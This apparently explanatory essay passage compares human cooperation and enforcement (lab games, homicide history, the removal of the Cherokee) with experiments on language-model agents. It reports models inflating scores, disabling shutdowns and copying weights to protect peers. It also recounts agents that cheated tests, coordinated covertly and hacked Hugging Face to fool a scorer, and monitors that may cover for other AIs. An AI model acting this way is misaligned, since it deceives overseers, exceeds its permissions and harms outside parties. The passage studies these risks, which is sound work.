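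Many people changed their behaviour as soon as they changed groups. Among those who moved to the group with punishment, 27 per cent went from contributing nothing to contributing everything, and 17 per cent of those who moved the other way did the reverse. Their values presumably hadn't changed between rounds, so this is good evidence for Barnett's emphasis on institutions.

But the institution also needed people with particular values. Punishing someone cost money and mostly benefited others, so a purely selfish player would have left it to somebody else. From the moment they joined the group, at least 15 per cent of participants contributed generously and punished those who didn't. Without them, the option to punish might have made little difference.

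Rewards worked much less well than punishment. When Gürerk offered a group whose members could only reward each other, contributions started fairly high and then declined. A group that could only punish did as well as one that could do both. People mostly rewarded those who were already contributing, which gave the others little reason to change.

People don't accept every kind of punishment. In *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, participants choosing among several systems all rejected one in which members punished each other without first being able to agree on what counted as proper behaviour. They preferred to be able to agree on this first, or to elect a judge to do the punishing. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, found that the popularity of a central punisher depended on the combination of how well people could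 observe each other's contributions and whether cooperative people were safe from punishment.

### When power brings more power

Everyone in Gürerk's experiment had the same ability to punish. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality*, Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some people can become more powerful than others. Their 288 participants played three-player games in which each player was either one person or a pair deciding together. In each round, a player could take a safe 60 points or join a common project. If all three joined and had equal power, each got 110. If only two joined, each got about 50, and a player who joined alone got about 40.

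Power determined how the project's members divided its output. After each round, players could spend points to win power for the next one. In half the sessions, a player's new share of power equaled her share of the spending. In the rest, each player's spending was weighted by the power she already had. If two players have 60 and 40 per cent of the power and each spends 10 points, the first rule makes them equal. The second keeps them at 60 and 40, and the weaker player would have to spend 15 points to match the stronger one's power.

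This advantage for incumbents can ruin the project for everyone. Given the payoffs, a player with less than about a tenth of the power does better to take the safe 60, even if the other two join. The other two then get only about 50 each on average, because the project needs all three. The contest can therefore drive out the weakest player, even though being needed gives her a lot of leverage.

When individuals played, cooperation was about 22 percentage points lower with the incumbency advantage than without it, and 27 points lower from the fifth round on. Cooperation tended towards zero over the course of a match.

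Cooperation also declined without the advantage, but more slowly. Across all the sessions, after a round in which everyone cooperated, each player cooperated again 81 per cent of the time. At that rate, all three would do so only about half the time if they decided independently. After a round in which nobody cooperated, each player cooperated 3 per cent of the time, so cooperation broke down much more easily than it recovered.

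### Homicide as states grew

The historical record covers larger groups and higher stakes than experiments do, but nobody assigned people to live with or without a state. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), the criminologist Manuel Eisner assembled estimates of European homicide rates since the Middle Ages. The estimates for England fall from around 20 killings a year per 100,000 people in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to about 1 in the twentieth. Many medieval estimates for other parts of western Europe are higher, and rates there also fell, though later in Italy than in the north.

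During the same centuries, governments took over the punishment of killers from families, who had often relied on revenge or compensation. Eisner doubts that state power alone explains the decline in homicide, because the two didn't always coincide. Italian cities had elaborate governments early and stayed violent for a long time, while homicide fell in the Low Countries even though no strong central state ruled them.

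The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that people gradually learned to control their impulses, partly because courts and kings rewarded self-control. If he was right, institutions changed people's values, so the European record can't cleanly separate the two explanations in Barnett's claim.

The early figures are also rough. Historians have to estimate both a medieval town's population and the number of killings its officials recorded. Some victims would have survived with modern medicine, but doctors probably couldn't save many more of them until the late nineteenth century, and most of the decline had happened by then.

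### Violent death without a state

Societies without a state should be a more direct test. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker reported that an average of about 15 per cent of deaths were violent at 21 archaeological sites, most of them the burial places of people who lived without states. His figure for the whole twentieth century, including deaths from wars, genocides and man-made famines, was about 3 per cent.

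The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected in *Pinker's List* (2013) that the sites were a poor sample. Archaeologists write more about mass graves than about ordinary cemeteries, so a list of well-known sites will contain too many massacres. Suppose violent deaths make up 40 per cent of deaths at two cemeteries and 2 per cent at eight others. The true average is 9.6 per cent, but a list containing both violent cemeteries and only two of the others would give 21 per cent.

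Skeletal evidence can also lead researchers to undercount killings. An arrow through the stomach may leave no mark on the bones, so even a careful count misses some deaths by violence.

Most written accounts of living foragers date from after contact with states, which may have changed how much they fought. Traders may have brought guns and new things to fight over, while colonial police may have suppressed older feuds. *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War* (Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg, 2013) used such accounts to count 148 killings in 21 societies, nearly half of them in a single society. More than half the killings were committed by one person acting alone, often over a personal quarrel. This is a good reason to doubt that foragers were constantly at war, but a count of killings doesn't give a person's risk of being killed.

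Some societies without states were clearly very violent, and others seem to have been fairly peaceful. The average level of violence is too uncertain to use for estimating how much violence a lack of law would cause among AI systems.

### When states do the killing

Homicide statistics leave out most of the people whom governments kill. The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands through fighting, hunger and disease. It took place in the middle of Europe's long decline in homicide, so a farmer might have been less likely than his great-grandfather to be killed in a brawl but much more likely to starve because an army had taken his grain.

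Governments have also killed large numbers of their own people. Between 1975 and 1979, the Khmer Rouge government of Cambodia executed, starved or worked to death perhaps 1.7 million of the country's roughly 8 million people. That is more than 5,000 deaths a year per 100,000 people, or about 250 times the homicide rate in medieval England. Weak enforcement can hardly explain these deaths, because the government had enough power to move whole cities into the countryside and decide who ate.

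An enforcer can prevent many small conflicts and still be the greatest danger its subjects face. Disasters caused by enforcers are much rarer than murders, so one peaceful century is only limited evidence that the next will be peaceful. The same caution would apply to a powerful AI system appointed to keep order among other AI systems.

### A peace that left out the Cherokee

A legal order can also keep the peace among its members while helping them take what outsiders own. *Competition or Collusion* describes a theory in which powerful elites stop fighting each other because fighting is expensive. They form organisations that let them share the profits, at first at the expense of the peasants. Later the organisations include the peasants too, and the modern state emerges.

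By the late 1820s the Cherokee had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper, and many of them farmed much as their white neighbours did. Treaties with the United States guaranteed their land. Georgia wanted the part within its borders, especially after prospectors found gold there. It declared Cherokee law void and barred Cherokees from testifying in most court cases that involved white people, so a Cherokee farmer whose white neighbour stole his cattle would generally need a white witness to prove it.

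In 1832, the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and that same year it divided the land into lots and gave them to its white citizens by lottery. Thousands of settlers who might have fought over the best lots could accept the draw instead, because the state's courts would enforce it.

In 1835, a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty that gave up the land. Most of the nation rejected the treaty, but the Senate approved it by one vote more than it needed. In 1838, soldiers rounded up the Cherokees who had stayed. About 16,000 people had to go west, and a common estimate is that 4,000 of them died.

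The Cherokee and Georgia wanted the same land. Their values were hardly incompatible, since the Cherokee had adopted much of their neighbours' way of life. The Cherokee had been more secure in the eighteenth century, when rival European empires competed for their help. By the 1830s they had no such ally, which fits Mohseni's claim that weak parties need leverage. Georgia's law worked well enough for the people it was meant to serve but did not protect the Cherokee. This is a serious difficulty for the hope that people can rely on a law that AI systems keep among themselves.

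### What carries over to AI systems

Some of these results depend mainly on incentives. If stealing pays and nobody can deter it, an AI system has the same reason to steal as a student does. An advantage that grows with use should push weaker parties out of a joint project, whether they are people or machines. Other results depend on features of people that AI systems may lack.

People are close to equal in strength. The richest student in the stealing experiment started with about one and a half times as much as the poorest, and five angry students could ruin any other. Under the rules of Gürerk's experiment, someone in a group of eight who contributes nothing ends up 16 units better off than if they had contributed everything. The other seven can cancel this gain by spending a total of 6 units.

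Suppose the free-rider is an AI system that is ten times harder to hurt, so that each unit spent on punishment takes only 0.3 units from it. The other seven would have to spend 54 units, or nearly 8 each. Each would gain only 4 from the AI's full contribution, so they would do better to let it free-ride unless one punishment kept it contributing for several rounds.

People also can't copy themselves. An elected judge may be a fair solution among eight people, but an AI system that could make eight voting copies of itself would outnumber them. Punishment works differently too, because a person who loses everything has nothing left to play with, whereas an AI system may care little about losing one copy if the others keep what it took.

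Shared values are harder to see because people take them for granted. The students who returned stolen units had some common idea of fairness, and the people who paid to punish free-riders were angry or principled enough to do so. All of them knew that the experiment would end and they would go home. They had also grown up in societies with police and courts, so they brought habits learned under law into experiments that had none. AI systems trained on human writing might pick up similar habits, but they might also describe the habits well without having them.

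Even a good model of how people behave can fail when the rules change. *Learning to Respect Property by Refashioning Theft into Trade* used software agents adjusted to match human behaviour in an economy with protected property. When the experimenters removed the protection and made theft free, the agents failed to predict the behaviour of people, who invented their own property convention. Applying a model of people to AI systems is a bigger step than applying it to other people under new rules.

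The Cherokee case is closer than the laboratory experiments to the situation people might face with much stronger AI systems, because one side had far more power and wanted what the other owned. But the Cherokee did not shape the settlers' values, whereas people build AI systems and, for now, can test, retrain or decline to deploy one whose values look dangerous.

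## What experiments with AI agents and incidents of 2026 show

Researchers have put language models into many of the situations in which the last section described people. A language model produces text. It becomes an agent when software describes its situation to it in a prompt and carries out the action it chooses. Some of what looks like an agent's character may therefore come from the prompt.

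### Robbers who accepted a ruler

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people without a government would fight constantly until they submitted to a common ruler. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Artificial Leviathan* with nine agents run by GPT-3.5. Each agent started with some land and two days' food. Every day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. The victim of a robbery could resist or submit. An agent that submitted let the robber take whatever it wanted from then on, and in return expected the robber to protect it against the other agents.

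In all four runs with the standard settings, the agents ended up under a single ruler. The following averages come from 85 runs, most of them with at least one setting changed.

| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | Under a single ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted robberies | 39% | 4% |
| Robberies the victim resisted | 31% | 1% |
| Farming | 48% | 74% |
| Offers to trade | 13% | 23% |

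The rules of the simulation explain much of this outcome. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought its own subordinates with it, so eight submissions were enough to put nine agents under one ruler. Subordinates also could not resist their superior, so resistance was bound to fall. The figures count actions and don't show how much food the ruler took. Agents accepted about a third of trade offers before they had a ruler and slightly less than a third afterwards.

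It is also odd that the agents submitted at all, because the prompt told them to do so only if they were absolutely sure they would rarely win a fight. Strength had little effect on who won. With typical values, an agent of strength 0.9 would beat one of strength 0.5 only about 60 per cent of the time, so the weaker agent had little reason to give up permanently. Some agents may therefore have submitted after a run of bad luck.

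The prompt described the agents as self-interested and gave them a desire for survival, pleasure, peace and status. No agent gave anything away, which Dai and colleagues attribute to these instructions. They also varied the numbers in the prompt that set each agent's aggressiveness and greed, and found only weak links with what the agents did. This may not support Barnett's view that institutions matter more than values, because GPT-3.5 may have made little use of the numbers, leaving the agents' values essentially unchanged.

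Technical settings mattered more. Agents normally remembered their last 30 events. When they remembered only one day, they took over 90 days on average to reach a single ruler, and sometimes never did. Another setting restricts a model to its more likely words. When Dai and colleagues tightened it by half, the agents did nothing but rob and resist. A society that can go from order to permanent war when this setting changes is a weak basis for predicting what more capable AI systems will do.

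### Shared fish and a choice of groups

Agents can also ruin each other without attacking. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the limit. If every agent takes 10 tons, the lake stays full. If every agent takes 11, the stock falls to 90 tons after one month, 70 after two and 30 after three, and the agents catch the last fish in the fourth.

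Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and on two similar problems, a pasture and a polluted river. Each model ran five times on each problem. Most of the models never kept the resource going for the full twelve months, but GPT-4o did so in eight of its fifteen runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven and GPT-4-turbo in six.

The agents had no reason to hate each other, and all of them would have caught more fish in the long run by limiting their catch. Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their choices. Letting the agents communicate reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and they spent most of their conversations negotiating.

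The resource also lasted significantly longer when one added sentence told the agents that if everyone took more than a certain amount, there would be less next month. *Reproducibility Study of “Cooperate or Collapse”* (2025) gives the wording. Piatti and colleagues base the sentence on universalization, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also gave the agents the safe limit, which they would otherwise have had to calculate, and this may have helped as much as the moral reasoning.

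GovSim's agents could complain about a greedy agent but had no formal way to punish it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models punish each other by adapting Gürerk's experiment, in which people chose between a group with punishments and rewards and a group without. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds without talking to each other, and each could put up to 20 tokens a round into a common pot. Most models had five runs, but o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini had one each because of their cost.

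| | Average contribution | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Gürerk's experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini eventually stopped contributing. It often wrote that it could earn more by keeping its tokens, which is true for a selfish player in a group without sanctions. The prompts did not suggest a goal, so each model's choices came largely from its training. Llama and o1-mini behaved much the same when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs and the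 wording.

The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* is slightly too strong, because the reasoning models differed from the others in many ways besides reasoning. o3-mini allows a closer comparison, since it ran at three levels of reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, while its earnings fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0, although the last figure comes from a single run. At high effort, each copy would have earned about 47.5 tokens without sanctions. Instead, the copies lost more than 10 tokens each per round by punishing one another, and finished with less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

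Llama's methods also reduced its earnings. Its copies contributed the most but earned less than GPT-4o's copies, which almost never punished anyone. Evidently, a group can cooperate for a while on rewards alone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether models that punish so rarely understand deterrence, and a group like GPT-4o's might do badly against a determined thief.

Ruthenis argues that similar reasoners can cooperate by predicting each other. Seven copies of o1-mini, which are about as similar as reasoners can be, still kept their tokens. But the prompt called the others "participants", so o1-mini had little reason to suppose it was playing against itself.

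None of these three experiments assigned the same agents to an enforced law in some runs and to none in others. The agents in *Artificial Leviathan* made their own ruler, GovSim had no enforcer, and the models in Gürerk's game chose their group. More recent work studies the institutions directly. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines agents that govern themselves in GovSim and cites other recent studies of elected leaders, sanctions and reputation.

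### Models that protect other models

Ruthenis expects AI systems to work together against people because they would gain by it. They might also do so out of something like sympathy. Yujin Potter and colleagues tested this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) by giving eight models routine office tasks in which following instructions would lead to another AI being shut down. All eight sometimes protected the other AI.

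In one task, the model marked twenty of the other AI's answers, which were bad enough to fail, with information that a low score would lead to the other AI's shutdown. In another, it could also edit the file that controlled the shutdown. In a third, it had to move recent files off a server that was about to close, but the other AI's weights, the numbers that make up a model, were too old to qualify. Some models inflated the marks, disabled the shutdown or copied the weights off the server. The rate of such behaviour reached 99 per cent in some cases.

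Nobody told the models to protect anything. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the models learned about their relationship with the other AI from documents they read during the task. But those documents described the relationship favorably or unfavorably. They recorded how well the two had worked together and included a trust score, which was 9.5 out of 10 for a good colleague and 2.1 for a bad one. The models protected good colleagues more, but they also protected some bad ones.

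The researchers offered two interpretations, according to Fortune (2026). The models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or they might have "something resembling AI solidarity". The difference matters for people because an AI that dislikes harming anyone would be unlikely to join a war against humanity, while one that sides with other AIs might.

A later study, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested this by replacing the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. It found no significant difference in how readily four models bent the rules for a person and for an AI. This favours the first interpretation, and the comparison may even understate how readily the models protect people, since losing a job is less serious than being deleted.

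If each comparison had fifty runs on each side, as in the main part of the replication, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points. The design also never makes a model choose between an AI and a person. A model that treats both equally well here might still favour one when helping it means harming the other. Potter and colleagues have begun to study that kind of dilemma separately. Similarly, a test of whether a model is loyal to its own developer's models would need a situation in which one of them gains and a rival developer's model loses.

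The replication repeated the original scenarios with five of the eight models and mostly confirmed the effect of a good relationship, but the rates varied, and those for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original figures by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it ran that model again with the same software. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its colleague more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often. Within one family of models, smaller models generally protected their colleagues more than larger ones.

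The tendency does not seem to come from one stage of training either. In OLMo-3-7B, a small model with published intermediate versions, the combined rate of protective behaviour was 16.3 after the first stage the study could test, 17.5 after the second and 15.1 in the finished model. Copying weights became rarer (9.1 to 2.8), but behaving well only under observation became more common (0.7 to 5.0). A developer who checked only for copied weights would therefore have thought training had solved most of the problem.

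Many plans for controlling AI rely on some systems to check others. In Mohseni's example, misaligned systems die out when monitors catch 30 per cent of them. If the monitors covered for a third of the offenders they caught, detection would fall to 20 per cent and cheating would work at least as well as honesty. Monitors that were biased towards the systems they assess could do this without conspiring or seeking anything for themselves.

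### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into some of its systems.

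These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another research organisation. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, and METR did not check OpenAI's claims, so the two reports do not independently confirm the same facts.

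Most of the agents did not intend to harm Hugging Face when they started. Many had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, and they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the correct answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents therefore tried to fool the scoring program, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI had never switched on the check they expected, so they could have passed with the answers they already had.

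Some of the cooperation was impressive. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of their work. The agents developed signals for claiming a job or stopping another agent's job. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group's research and they were generally inclined to help their peers.

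Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack. But those agents had all joined an unauthorised message board first. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6 per cent of those OpenAI launched, and most of the others may never have found it. At least one agent on the board refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A reader commenting on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it.

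The sacrifices look less remarkable given how little the agents gave up. Recruiters looked for agents that had little of their budget left, and reminded some that they had already spoiled their own chances. When an agent has almost nothing to lose and the group is large, even slight concern for others is enough reason to volunteer. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing by itself, and an experiment would end that chance but raise the chance of each of 700 others by 0.1 percentage points. The others would gain 0.7 expected passes in total, so the agent should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at only 3 per cent of its own.

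### Why this was an easy alliance

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar training and the same kind of task. An OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That training may have led them to help their peers where they should not have, but METR did not investigate how much of their behaviour it explained.

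The agents also had no prize to divide. If one agent passed its test, the others could still pass theirs, and a trick for fooling the scorer would work as well for a thousand agents as for one. A successful agent therefore had no reason to turn on its allies, unlike the parties in Acemoglu's model, who distrust each other because the winners can take each other's share.

A better test of whether AI systems with different values can ally would have been an exam with only one prize, or a mix of agents from rival developers, each with an owner who wanted the others to fail. METR mentions that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. This suggests that the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's agents, but it does not show that one company's agents would trust another's.

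METR reports that the agents' coordination occasionally broke down into conflicts. Evidently, copies of the same model working towards the same goal can still clash over shared equipment. They can also all make the same mistake. Over a thousand agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, and a more varied group might have been more likely to include an agent that tested whether the check existed.

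The argument between Barnett and his critic about whether an AI's escape is a technical or a political failure also applies to this incident. OpenAI wanted its agents to stay isolated and keep to the permitted method, and they did neither, so the failure was technical by the test used for Mark's recommendation system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks and says that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

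The agents were willing to break the rules, and almost nothing stopped them. Both facts matter for the dispute over values and institutions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR also thinks that the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. If so, the same agents, with the same inclinations, would have done much less damage under ordinary enforcement. But nobody has tested this, and agents that aimed to fool one scorer might also have tried to fool the filters.

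### AI agents on opposing sides

Barnett expects AI systems to end up on opposite sides because their owners do. The closest parallel in the Hugging Face incident came afterwards, when copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, helped METR investigate it. METR had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of words long, and gave most of the reading to these copies.

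The copies that worked for METR seem to have tried to do the job, but they did not always do it well. They missed data, invented differences between two sets of records, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had written an innocent description for a harmful change to Hugging Face's software. The copy that reviewed this did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. A second copy, asked to check the first one's work, thought the first might have been too harsh.

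METR did not catch its assistants lying, but says it might not have noticed if they had. Either poor judgment or loyalty to other copies could produce the same lenient report. Researchers could test for this by giving the same model similar transcripts of misconduct by people, its own copies and a rival company's model, and seeing which it excuses most.

Experimenters can also create an opponent by instruction. Piatti and colleagues let four copies of GPT-4o share a resource for three months, then added a fifth, prompted to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The resource lasted the full year in five of fifteen runs, compared with eight without the newcomer. That difference could be due to chance, but the agents' shares also became much less equal. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large amount at first, then took less after the others talked to it.

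This is a small example of agents with different values reaching a settlement without an enforcer. We can't easily tell how much the newcomer's values differed from the others', because all five agents were the same model and only the newcomer's instructions were different. If a few conversations can persuade an agent to give up the greed it was assigned, it may have been only weakly greedy. An AI that had become greedy through training might be harder to persuade.

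Rivalry between different owners' agents will often be too ordinary to attract attention. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggling over a used van have opposed interests, but neither is likely to sabotage the other while a court can enforce the sale. Cases in which each agent could damage the other and expected to get away with it would be more informative.

### Assigned goals and small stakes

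The studies differ in how much of the agents' behaviour came from instructions.

| | What people told the agents | What the agents decided |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | To be self-interested, and how submission worked | Whom to rob and when to submit |
| Piatti and colleagues | The rules, and for the newcomer to be selfish | How much to take and what to say |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | The rules, with no stated goal | Which group to join, how much to give and whom to punish |
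| Potter and colleagues | To do an office task, with a record of a past relationship | Whether to break the rules for a colleague |
| METR | To pass a test by one permitted method | To cheat, communicate and help each other |

The lower rows give better evidence of learned tendencies. In the last two, the agents acted against their instructions, but people had still set up the situations. Potter and colleagues made the other AI's survival depend on what the model did, and OpenAI unintentionally gave many agents a task they could pass only by cheating. These cases show that models can act on goals nobody gave them, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

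The goals were also short-lived. An agent's goal in the Hugging Face incident was to pass a test that would be over in days. It had no property to protect, no long-term plans and no reason to fear what its allies would do after they won. Most of the reasons for war in Fearon's and Powell's models depend on someone becoming stronger or weaker in the future, so even a selfish AI has little reason to start a preventive war if its run will end in a few days.

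The tokens and fish were worth even less, because the models could not spend them, whereas people in Gürerk's experiment took real money home. A model may treat such a game as a puzzle with a correct answer, and o1-mini's remarks about maximising its payoff read like a student's answer to an economics question. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, possibly better, as a result.

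Most of these models are already out of date. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1-mini are several generations behind the best systems of 2026, and results from Gemini 3 Flash changed within months even though the model's name stayed the same. A more useful experiment would run for months with agents from competing developers and let them keep and build on their resources, with a court in some runs and none in others. It would cost far more than another fishing game, and researchers would have to keep the agents contained within the experiment.
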